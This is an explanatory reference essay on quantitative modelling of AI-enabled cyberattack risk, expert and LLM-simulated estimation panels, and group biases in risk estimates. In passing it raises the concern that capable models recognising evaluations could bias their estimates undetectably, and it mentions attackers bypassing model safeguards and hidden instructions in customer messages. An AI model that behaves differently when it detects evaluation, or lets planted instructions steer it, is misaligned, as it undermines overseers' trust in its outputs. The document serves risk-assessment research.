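A frontier AI developer has no record of attacks with a model it hasn't released, and the question of how much damage criminals could do with it is too broad for most people to answer sensibly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) replaces it with four smaller questions about one kind of attack: how many groups would attempt it, how many attempts each would make in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success would do. The paper splits the chance of success into the stages an attacker has to get through, then multiplies all the estimates together.

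### Multiplying the stages

Here is an abstract attack with invented numbers. Ten groups make five attempts each a year, or 50 in total. Every attempt has to get through four stages, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2:

> 50 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 expected success a year

At $2 million per success, the expected loss is $2 million a year. Now suppose the team overstates each stage by half, which is easy to do without data:

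> 50 × 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.3 ≈ 5 expected successes a year

The error in each of the four estimates is modest, but together they make the result five times too high. If the team also overstates the number of groups, the attempts per group and the harm, each by half, the expected loss is 17 times too high. A mixture of high and low guesses would distort the result less because the errors would offset each other. But someone who thinks AI helps attackers a great deal will probably lean toward high estimates at every stage.

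The choice of stages can also distort the result. Each extra stage lowers the product, so a stage belongs in the chain only if failing it would stop the attack. If people already allowed for the risk of detection when estimating the other stages, adding an "avoids detection" stage at 0.5 wrongly halves the overall probability. Murray and colleagues sometimes leave that stage out for this reason. Alternative routes raise the probability. If an attacker can try two independent methods, with chances of success of 0.2 and 0.3, the chance that at least one works is 0.2 + 0.3 − (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.44.

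### Why each probability depends on the earlier stages

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one applies to the attempts that got through the earlier stages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people trying to cheat the retailer's agent must pass four checks. Half are practised fraudsters, who pass each check 90% of the time, and the rest are opportunists, who pass 10% of the time. If everybody faced every check, half would pass each one, and multiplying the four 50% pass rates gives about 6%.

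The true figure is about 33%, because 66% of the fraudsters get past all four checks and almost none of the opportunists do. After the first check, nine out of ten of the people left are fraudsters, so the second check stops far fewer of them:

> 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 ≈ 0.33

The team should therefore ask, "Of the attempts that pass the first check, what share pass the second?"

AI can link stages in the same way, since a model that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, and that this is rarely justified. Estimating the link between each pair of parameters soon becomes impractical, because five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Murray and colleagues avoid much of the problem by asking for the probability of success at each stage, given success at the previous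 stage and a stated level of AI ability. However, their method records only success or failure at each stage, so an intruder who leaves obvious traces counts the same as one who leaves none.

### From a test score to a probability

Developers test their models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. An earlier study from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, asked experts to translate benchmark results into the probability that an attack succeeds. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, focused on the creation of working malware, one stage of a cyberattack on a large company. They told the experts that a criminal group without AI has a 25% chance of success at this stage, an estimate from professional forecasters.

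The experts then looked at five exercises from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours per exercise. For each exercise, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve, and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. The experts worked online in two panels, with 15 minutes per exercise to read, estimate, discuss and estimate again.

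Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question. On average, the rest thought that the AI models of late 2024 would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65%.

The two groups disagreed, which these ranges don't show. For the fourth exercise, the final answers were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group and 33% and 33% in the other, so the average of 48% matches no one's answer. Members of the higher group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. The lower group thought that real attacks involve many connected problems that a tidy puzzle leaves out, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. One person in the higher group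 moved from 40% to 55% after the discussion.

Murray and colleagues point out that more exercises wouldn't settle this argument, because the two groups disagree about what solving one shows. They recommend "uplift studies", which compare how people perform with and without AI help. They also warn that the panel was small and had little time, and that some participants felt pushed towards higher answers because the exercises came in order of difficulty. The experts had to guess how well defended the company was, how long the attackers had, and whether the model could solve each exercise reliably or had done so only once. The same kinds of gaps made "How likely is a data leak?" unanswerable for the retailer.

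### Nine attack models and one human panel

Later in 2025, Murray and colleagues extended the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, they first used past incidents to estimate the risk without useful AI, and had a specialist review the figures. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had AI models at each of five increasing levels of ability.

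Human experts made these estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each specialist had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each of these 50 estimates used IDEA's four-question format and required written reasons. After an online discussion, the specialists went through the estimates again. The researchers say the process takes weeks or months.

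The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%, while counts have no upper limit. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's, as they should if they take the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave an answer that was a third of the no-AI figure, apparently having ignored that figure, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI.

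To calculate the total risk, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Keeping each expert's answers together preserves the differences between experts, which averaging at each stage would hide. If one expert had given the four correct stage probabilities in the abstract example and another the four inflated ones, their separate results would be 1 and 5.1 successes a year, which average 3. Averaging their probabilities at each stage before multiplying would give 2.4.

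For the other eight attacks, the researchers used only simulated experts. They prompted one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five security specialists with different backgrounds, and a human specialist then checked for implausible answers. On the ransomware attack, which both panels estimated, the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps multiply, since halving three quantities cuts the total to an eighth. For some levels of AI ability, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated panel's.

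Some of the simulated answers were inconsistent. The simulated experts were told that an AI model able to solve a hard task could also solve all the easier ones, yet they sometimes gave it less effect on risk than a weaker model. In two of the nine attack models, the best AI available in 2025 appeared to *reduce* the risk. The researchers think this was partly because the simulated experts assumed AI tools could mislead skilled attackers, and partly because their ranges were too narrow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack usually costs its victim $1 million but has a 5% chance of costing $40 million, for an average of $2.95 million. If a simulated expert raises the usual cost to $1.2 million but leaves out the $40 million case, the average falls to $1.2 million, and AI appears to have made attacks less costly.

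The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards and that defenders don't respond. The models use hacking benchmarks even for stages that depend on deceiving people, because no suitable benchmark met the researchers' criteria. The method also has trouble with attacks that nobody attempts today, because multiplying zero attempts by any amount of AI assistance still gives zero.

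### Running a whole panel with language models

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with a simulated panel, using GPT-5.1, in 11 minutes for about $11. In their method, Scalable Delphi, a language model plays five experts, each with a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence analyst. Another instance of the model acts as mediator and summarises the answers and arguments between rounds.

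When Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on predicting AI agents' benchmark scores, the average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average score of the other agents. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98 for the two leading commercial models. When the names of the agents and benchmarks were hidden, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests the panels had been using prior information about the agents. They don't seem to have been repeating memorized scores, since the models were wrong by 13 to 19 points when asked for Cybench scores from memory.

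This is good evidence that a panel can place one AI agent among others whose scores it can see. Estimating how many criminal groups a new model would attract is a rather different task, and the panels did worse at it, at least if the human experts are any guide. These are the final median estimates for the ransomware attack at the highest level of AI ability, with the total calculated here by multiplying them:

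| Panel | Criminal groups | Attempts per group a year | Attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures, without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

Multiplying the medians, which is only a rough guide, gives the Claude panel a total about 13 times the human experts'. The written reasons don't explain the gap. Both simulated panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but assumed very different amounts of growth.

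On the malware question, GPT-5.1's answers differed by 5 points on average from those of the human group with the higher estimates, while the two human groups differed from each other by nearly 17. The model's closeness to the higher group offers limited reassurance, because that group had only three members for some exercises and may have been wrong. In a third comparison, Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study in which specialists had estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050, with strong warming, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, while the specialists gave 120.

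The most instructive failure concerned the size of ransom payments. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that their average payment is $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz wanted estimates of how AI would change the $550,000, but the question referred to the average over all successful attacks. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel therefore started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. They were right on a literal reading, though the human experts had all used $550,000. If a risk model has a separate stage for whether the victim pays, using $165,000 counts the 30% twice.

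In the Claude panel, the one simulated expert who had read the question as intended gave $575,000. After the mediator's summary noted that one estimate was much higher than the rest, this expert lowered its answer to $275,000, saying it was an outlier. Its counterpart in the GPT panel kept its answer and explained why the others' were lower. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten simulated experts gave initial estimates within 6% of $550,000. A human panel would have been much harder to reconvene, so being able to find such a mistake and rerun the study is a real advantage of the method. But the researchers looked for the mistake because they had human answers to compare with, which most users of simulated panels won't have.

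### Do five personas give five opinions?

Shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging, and a formula shows by how much. If the errors of *n* panellists all have the same variance, and every pair has a correlation of *r*, their average is as good as that of

> n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent panellists. With five panellists and an invented correlation of 0.8, that is 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2.

Nobody has measured this correlation for AI misuse, where the true answers are unknown, but the personas seem to add little variety. In the repeat of the ransomware study, first estimates differed by 2.4 points between personas on the same language model and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with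 five identical "superforecasters" changed the panels' answers by only 2 or 3 points.

All five may agree closely because they are right or, as the ransom question shows, because they share a misreading. Using a second model would not have exposed that misreading, because the GPT and Claude panels made the same mistake equally often. If the retailer's team wants simulated estimates, it should get them from models made by several companies and count each model as roughly one opinion, however many personas it plays. Lorenz and Fritz likewise recommend judging uncertainty from first-round answers and from disagreement between models, because a panel's final-round answers understate it.

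The Forecasting Research Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard launched in September 2026, reports the median of forecasts from four leading models. At launch, the median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe, again meaning the deaths of at least 10% of the world's people, was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. The human panel's forecasts were 0.3% and 2%.

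The institute allows only one model per family, but the four at launch included two from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5). Two models from one company may well share training data and methods, so AIRO probably has fewer than four independent forecasts. Even so, the forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. AIRO asks for the probability of the outcome without dividing it into stages, so the forecasts alone don't show which step accounts for the differences.

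The institute supports such forecasts by reporting that an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That is a serious result, but a benchmark can only score forecasts whose outcomes are known, so it can't show whether a model is right to give an unprecedented catastrophe a 6% chance instead of 2%.

### Disputes about how to build the models

The 22 experts at a workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported on in September 2026 disagreed about how much detail a risk model needs. SaferAI proposed modelling particular attacks stage by stage. Jackson and colleagues proposed a larger Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each event to the things that affect its probability. A network can include defences and show that one cause affects several stages, but it needs far more numbers. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each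 of 8 combinations, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Some participants doubted that the extra detail was worthwhile when the data are so poor, since it can make a guess look accurate. People behind both proposals helped write the report, which doesn't recommend one over the other.

Participants mostly agreed that the field will need several models for different purposes. A model that helps a company choose between safeguards may be no use for deciding whether a risk is tolerable. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models can give very different figures for annual damage and still be useful if they rank the safeguards in the same order. That seems right unless the ranking comes from an assumption the models share.

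Any set of scenarios leaves some out, so the workshop suggested treating many current results as lower bounds on the total risk. They are lower bounds only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high. In the abstract example, a team that overstated every stage would report a minimum of five successes a year when the true number for that attack was one.

Participants also disagreed about who should supply the estimates. Few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack well. Skilled general forecasters might replace them for some questions, but participants weren't sure this would work for highly technical ones. One objection to using language models is that they resemble the systems whose danger they are estimating. Jackson and colleagues worry that as models become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, their estimates could become biased in ways that are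 hard to detect. Policymakers may also trust them less than human experts, even when their forecasts are as good.

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past catastrophes, so the workshop looked for weaker tests. One is to vary each input and see how much the result changes. When a model simply multiplies its factors together, doubling any of them doubles the result, so the most useful factor to investigate is usually the one with the widest range of plausible values. For the ransomware attack at the highest level of AI ability, that may be the number of criminal groups, for which the three panels' estimates ranged from 27 to 175.

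## How group discussion distorts estimates

In the ransomware study, one simulated expert read a question correctly but still more than halved its answer after a summary listed that answer as an outlier. People do much the same in meetings. They also stay close to the first number they hear, follow whoever talks most, and keep quiet about facts that nobody else mentions. Unlike production blocking, which reduces the number of ideas a group produces, these effects change the group's estimates.

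### The first number spoken

When people hear a number before making an estimate, their estimate tends to move towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. In the classic experiment, people spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members are African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% when it had stopped at 65.

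Software developers anchor on questions about their own work. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen, in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, report on 410 professionals from seven countries. The researchers asked some of them, chosen at random, whether they had written more than one line of code an hour on their last project. They asked the others whether they had written fewer than 200. Everyone then estimated the real figure. Some of the developers had just attended a workshop of two to three hours on biases in judgement, including anchoring. These are the average estimates in the four countries that the researchers used to judge the workshop, leaving out the highest and lowest fifth of answers:

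| | Asked "more than 1?" | Asked "fewer than 200?" |
|---|---|---|
| No workshop | 13 lines an hour | 86 lines an hour |
| Workshop | 10 lines an hour | 31 lines an hour |

The workshop seems to have helped a lot, but the second group's estimates were still three times the first group's. The researchers didn't assign people to the workshop at random. Those who attended answered the question straight afterwards, when they were probably on their guard, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts.

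Telling people to ignore the number doesn't help much either. In an earlier study that Shepperd and colleagues describe, a customer's expectations shifted developers' time estimates even though the developers knew the customer wasn't competent to judge. When asked later, the developers said the expectations had influenced them only a little or not at all. The wording of a request can also shift estimates. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik found in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation* that software professionals gave much lower effort estimates when asked how much they could complete in a given number of hours than when asked how long the work would take.

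These effects may be weaker when real work is at stake. Aranda (2011), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, reviews a field experiment that paid 46 companies to estimate the same five projects. Misleading information affected their estimates much less than laboratory studies suggest.

In a risk meeting, an anchor can push the estimate up or down. The retailer's product manager would push it down by opening with "this must be well under 1%". Having everyone write an answer before anyone speaks removes that anchor, but not a number in the briefing or in the question itself. The 10% on a story card is also an anchor, though a base rate from comparable companies is a better starting point than a manager's hunch.

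### The person everyone listens to

People may adopt a senior colleague's number because they think he knows more, or because disagreeing with him is awkward. Weir's workshop with the dominant product owner may be an example.

The closest controlled evidence concerns talkativeness. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, put 4,000 people into groups of 20 to answer estimation questions. Half the groups discussed their question in a chat room for three minutes, while members of the other groups saw only each other's estimates. In the chat groups, the average answer was more likely to improve if the person who sent the most messages had started on the same side of the average as the true answer, so talkative people did influence the result. But they were hardly any more accurate than the others. The correlation between talking and accuracy was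 0.05, and it was −0.01 in a reanalysis of older data.

The participants were anonymous strangers with no boss among them. Becker and colleagues suggest that status could have a stronger effect inside real organisations, which seems likely. Politeness may also explain some of what looks like anchoring. It Will Never Work in Theory (2012), a site that reviews software research, describes an experiment that tested whether hundreds of paid developers gave biased estimates partly because they wanted to please. The researchers propose that people who see themselves mainly through their relationships pay more attention to hints about what the other person wants to hear.

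Deference pushes an estimate towards whatever the senior person believes or would like to be true. At the retailer, that person is a product manager with a launch date. A head of security who gets the blame for every breach might push the estimate up instead. Becker and colleagues recommend that everyone contribute equally, though they didn't test this. Having the senior person answer last, or not at all, takes little effort and is hard to object to. Anonymous answers reduce deference more, but members of a six-person team often recognise one another's reasoning.

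### Facts that only one person knows

In a group discussion, a fact that everyone knows is more likely to come up than a fact that only one person knows. Suppose each of six people independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact known to all six then has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of being mentioned, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People have also based their first opinions mostly on the shared facts, so anyone who mentions a new fact has to persuade a group that already holds a view.

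Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. One candidate was the best on the full set of facts. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose him. In other groups, each member saw only some of the facts in his favour, which made him look worse than he was. Those groups still had all the facts between them, but only 18% chose him.

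Later experiments support the finding. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies with more than 3,000 groups. Groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. The experimenters chose the shared facts to favor a wrong answer, so ordinary teams should do better. Most of the tasks involved choosing between options, and none required estimating a probability.

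For the retailer, the missing fact is often a flaw that only one developer knows about, and leaving it out makes the estimate too low. When the developer of the record look-up estimated the risk that someone would steal the customer database, only she knew that the agent's account could read every record. The missing fact can also be reassuring, such as a control that only the tester has checked.

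The obvious remedy is to have people write down their reasons along with their numbers, and to ask each of them for something the others may not know. In the meta-analysis, groups that shared more of their unshared facts made better decisions, although more capable groups may simply do both. Disagreement also helps. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt et al., 2006) found that groups whose members favoured different options before the discussion solved these puzzles more often, even when nobody had started with the right one. A facilitator who smooths over early differences to save time may therefore lose the best chance of bringing out a hidden fact.

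### Does seeing other people's answers help?

Researchers disagree about conformity more than about anything else in this section. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 students in Zurich answer factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. They sat in separate cubicles, in sessions of 12, and answered each question five times. Between answers they saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's answers. They earned money for answers close to the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

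Seeing others' answers made the students' estimates much more alike, but didn't significantly reduce the error of the group's average. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, which made the range a worse guide for an outsider, even as the students became more confident.

The dispute is partly about whose accuracy counts. For any set of estimates,

> average squared error of the individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the estimates

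The two people from the start of this reference guess 4% and 14% when the truth is 10%. Their squared errors are 36 and 16, which average 26. Their mean of 9% has a squared error of 1, and the variance of their guesses is 25. If they compare notes and both settle on 9%, each becomes far more accurate, but the group's average is still off by one percentage point. An outsider who sees them agree on 9% also loses any hint that the answer might be 10%.

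Farrell pointed out that individual answers had improved in the Zurich data. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered that this is compatible with "collective tunnel vision". Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalysed six published experiments and found that estimates moved closer together in 90% of 2,236 trials. They conclude that communication usually makes individuals more accurate, even when it makes the group's average worse. However, a team that will report one combined figure needs the average to improve.

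Seeing other people's estimates can make a group's average more or less accurate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, randomly assigned people to networks where everyone had equally many contacts, networks where everyone saw one central person, or a control group. With equal contacts, the average moved towards the truth, because people with accurate answers changed them less. With a central person, the result depended on whether that person happened to pull the group the right way. Equal contacts don't reliably help, however. When people in a 2020 experiment exchanged only numbers, the average improved in 45 of 100 trials, which is no better than chance.

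Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of discussion in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*. At a public event, 5,180 people answered questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then formed groups of five. Each group had one minute per question to agree on an answer. Among the 280 groups with complete data, the average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of all 1,400 people's first answers. When people reconsidered questions that nobody had discussed, their answers improved by less than 3%, so a second chance to think can't explain the gain.

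In that study, a single group's agreed answer was not significantly better than the plain average of its five members' first guesses. The large gain came from combining the answers of several groups that had talked separately, but the retailer has only one team.

These studies disagree partly because the Zurich students saw other people's estimates without the reasons behind them, while the people at the event could argue. In a follow-up experiment with 100 people, Navajas and colleagues asked how the groups had reached agreement, and participants gave the highest rating to "We shared arguments and reasoned together."

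The other main difference is where the first answers lie relative to the truth. In the 2020 chat groups, discussion improved the average in 69% of trials when most people had started on the same side of the average as the truth, but in only 40% when most had started on the other side. The retailer's first answers on database theft were 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, with a mean of 5.3%. Four of the five are below the mean, so whoever dominates the discussion will probably pull it down, unless that person is the look-up developer. Pulling it down moves it towards the truth if the true figure is 1%, and away from the truth if it is 10%. The team can't tell beforehand which case it is in, because it doesn't know the true figure.

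*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) found in four experiments with 2,885 people that when a few of the first answers were extremely high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others. A few extreme guesses can badly distort a simple average, and a randomly chosen leader probably didn't make one of them. But a team can get the same protection by taking the median, without letting anyone dominate.

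*Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018) found in simulations that averaging beat discussion when members were about equally skilled. Discussion can adapt when some members know much more than others, as long as the group recognises who those members are.

Anonymity doesn't prevent conformity. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports substantial social influence in an experiment modelled on Delphi, where people saw only an anonymous summary. It also reports such influence on questions of pure logic. Rewards can make conformity worse. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) links paying people for their own accuracy to more copying. The retailer's safest course is to keep the first answers, exchange reasons as well as numbers, and report both rounds. If the spread shrinks and nobody can name a fact that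 changed their mind, the team shouldn't treat the narrower range as a sign of greater certainty.

### When a group becomes more extreme

Conformity pulls people towards the middle of the group, but sometimes the middle moves as well. If most members already lean one way, most of the arguments they hear will support that side, and the group may end up with a more extreme view than its average member held at the start. Psychologists call this group polarisation.

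Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, tested how deliberation changes judgements of severity. People in more than 500 mock juries first judged a case alone and then deliberated in groups of six. When they rated how severely to punish a company, juries tended to be more lenient than their median member in mild cases and harsher in serious ones. When they set damages in dollars, the amounts generally rose, especially when they were already high. A retailer's team that discusses the cost of a data breach might also raise its estimate, although the jurors were deciding what a company deserved, not predicting what it would pay.

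Discussion should push a group's likelihood estimates further in the direction the group already leaned. A team that thinks its launch is fairly safe may talk itself into thinking it is very safe. The team won't notice the shift, because its members will agree with one another more than before. At the public event, answers within each group moved closer together while the groups' averages moved further apart.

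Running two separate groups would reveal some of this distortion. Navajas and colleagues found that combining revised answers from people who had all been in different groups produced 26% less error on average than combining answers from the same number of people drawn from fewer groups. These were trivia questions, so the figure may not apply to risk estimates. Exchanging estimates doesn't necessarily polarise people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2019 experiment in which social influence made politically biased crowds more accurate and less polarised.

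### The database estimate, run two ways

Suppose the product manager starts the session on database theft by saying, "This is a one-in-a-thousand thing, isn't it?" The other five then answer aloud in turn. The look-up developer speaks last, after four low numbers. She says 2% and doesn't mention the account. The last two columns show the private answers from the earlier session. All the figures are invented.

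| Person | Aloud, after the manager's remark | Private first answer | Private second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy lawyer | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Refund developer | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Tester | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| Support supervisor | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| Record look-up developer | 2% | 20% | 15% |
| Mean | 0.76% | 5.3% | 6.2% |
| Expected loss from a $20 million theft | $152,000 | $1.06 million | $1.24 million |

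If people write their estimates down before the discussion, whoever thinks the risk is 20% records that figure before anyone can talk them out of it. Revealing all five estimates together then stops people from adjusting theirs to match the previous speaker's. The title of Frey and van de Rijt's paper, *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, gives a reason not to have people answer in turn. When 0.1% and 20% appear side by side, somebody has to ask why they differ, and the explanation comes up.

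Recording dissent doesn't change the mean of 6.2%. But if the report adds that one developer still estimates 15%, because the account can read every record and nobody has restricted it, the person who approves the launch can order that the account be restricted. With only the mean, that person would see a moderate risk and no particular reason to act.

The procedure can't supply knowledge that nobody on the team has. All five work for the retailer, and none has attacked a system like this one. If they have each halved their private estimates because they want to launch on time, every figure in the last two columns is half what it should be, and rules about speaking order won't reveal the error.

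### Errors that come with the people

An error that everyone shares survives averaging, however large the panel. If individual errors are otherwise independent,

> expected squared error of the average = (shared error)² + (variance of individual errors) / n

Suppose the members of a panel share an upward bias of 5 percentage points, and their independent errors around that bias have a standard deviation of 6 points. With six people, the typical error of the average is √(25 + 36/6), or about 5.6 points. With 600 people, it is still about 5.0. A larger panel gives a more precise estimate of what that kind of person thinks, but its average may not be much closer to the truth.

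Worried people may be more willing to join a panel about risk. If half the experts in a field put the chance of some disaster at 2% and half put it at 20%, the field's average is 11%. If the second half are four times as likely to accept an invitation, they will make up 80% of the panel, and its average will be 16.4%. Some members of the AI Delphi panel nominated themselves, and panels chosen in different ways have given very different figures for AI catastrophe. The higher figure may still be right, because people may have joined after studying the danger and finding good reasons to worry. An organiser can invite people from a fixed list, record who declines, and ask those who decline for a quick estimate to see whether their views differ from the panel's.

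Employees with a stake in the release have the opposite incentive. Private answers protect someone who believes the risk is high but is afraid to say so, but they don't correct the estimate of someone who has come to believe the risk is low because of his bonus. The retailer could have the product manager run the session without giving an estimate, as in the example, but the person who most wants to launch would still frame the question and write the summary. It would be better to have somebody outside the project do both, and to report the estimates of people with a stake separately from the others.

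Shared training is harder to spot because it looks like competence. If both developers learned security from the same course, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion, as with two personas run on one language model. Their estimates can be wrong in either direction, but will probably be too low for unfamiliar threats, such as instructions hidden in a customer's message. An outsider with a different background helps most here, provided the group hears that person's first answer before explaining how it does things.

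All these measures make a slant easier to see, but they don't necessarily remove it. If outsiders estimate 20% and employees estimate 4%, the retailer learns that its figure depends on whom it asks. To find out who is right, it still needs to test the system.

| Distortion | Direction of the push | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Towards the first number | Private first answers; training | Strong logic for private answers; one non-random trial of training |
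| Deference | Towards the senior or most talkative person's view | Private answers; senior person last | Mostly indirect |
| Hidden facts | Too low if the fact is a flaw | Written reasons; early disagreement | Good for choosing between options, little for probabilities |
| Conformity | Towards the group's middle, with too narrow a range | Exchange reasons; keep the first answers | Mixed |
| Polarisation | Further in the direction the group leans | Separate groups, then combine | One large study of trivia questions |
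| Self-selected worriers | Probably too high | Invite from a list; track refusals | Weak |
| Stake in the release | Probably too low | Outside facilitator; separate results | Weak |
| Shared training | Either way; probably too low for new threats | Members with other backgrounds | Weak |

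## Whether results from engineering teams apply to AI developers

Little of the evidence on structured estimates comes from companies that train frontier AI models. Most of it comes from programmers, students, mock juries and people guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower. Anyone who recommends these methods to an AI developer because they helped engineering teams relies on four premises:

1. The methods improved estimates in engineering teams.
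2. Whatever caused the improvement is also present at AI developers.
3. The quantities that AI developers estimate are similar to the ones the teams estimated.
4. A better estimate can change what the developer does.

The answer may differ between companies that build on another company's model and those that train frontier models themselves. The retailer's team is an ordinary product team of the first kind. A frontier AI developer has to consider what anyone in the world might do with its model. Few companies are in that position. The experts who led the drafting of the European Union's safety code for the most advanced models assumed it would apply to about 5–15 companies, according to their statement in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the code.

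### Did the methods improve estimates in engineering teams?

One team's effort estimates became somewhat more accurate when it used Planning Poker, though practice may explain the gain. The trials of Protection Poker and the story cards led people to discuss security, but nobody compared the resulting risk estimates with later events.

Other methods of risk analysis have the same gap. Tøndel and colleagues cite a 2013 review that found that risk analysis methods for IT systems had generally not been evaluated. They also cite a survey in which a quarter of information security professionals said their organisation or department rarely or never did risk analysis. Weir and colleagues note that evidence for risk-based security measures is missing for the early stages of product development, when teams need it most.

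The closest thing to a positive result is a study of the telecoms company Ericsson, described by Tøndel and colleagues. Ericsson's software teams analysed risks more often and in smaller pieces, and identified and handled them better than under the company's earlier process. The new process was also more cost-efficient, because the teams solved more problems themselves. But Ericsson added security staff to the teams at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the risk analysis. There are also no published details of how the teams estimated risk.

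The first premise is therefore reasonable for estimates of programming effort but unproven for estimates of risk. There is better support for the weaker claim that the methods bring out threats and reasons people would otherwise keep to themselves. That could be worth an afternoon of the retailer's time even if the estimates are no better, but it is a weaker basis for deciding whether to release a frontier model.

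### Would the same causes work at an AI developer?

Where group estimates improved, it was probably because people combined their knowledge of different parts of a job, committed to an answer before hearing the others, and had done similar jobs and seen how they turned out. The retailer's team can easily arrange the first two. It has that kind of experience with false refund claims, but not with hidden instructions.

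A frontier developer has more knowledge to combine than an engineering team. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, risk assessments can involve people from engineering, security, law and policy, as well as outside experts. The company also compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, both its own and other companies', which gives its staff a starting point.

An AI developer also has evidence that outsiders rarely see. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that its first assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI required access to non-public information and to their most capable internal models. A developer can also rerun part of an incident with one detail changed, which a retailer could hardly do with a burglary.

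Commercial pressure works against these advantages. The retailer's product manager wants to launch on time, but the retailer itself would pay for a disclosure, so it has some reason to want the true figure. A frontier developer might bear only a small part of the harm from an attack that strangers carry out with its model. In a workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on, participants expected developers to have strong incentives to understate their systems' risks. They thought even an international body that combined several groups' estimates would face this pressure, and gave the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments have used the need for consensus to push for cautious conclusions.

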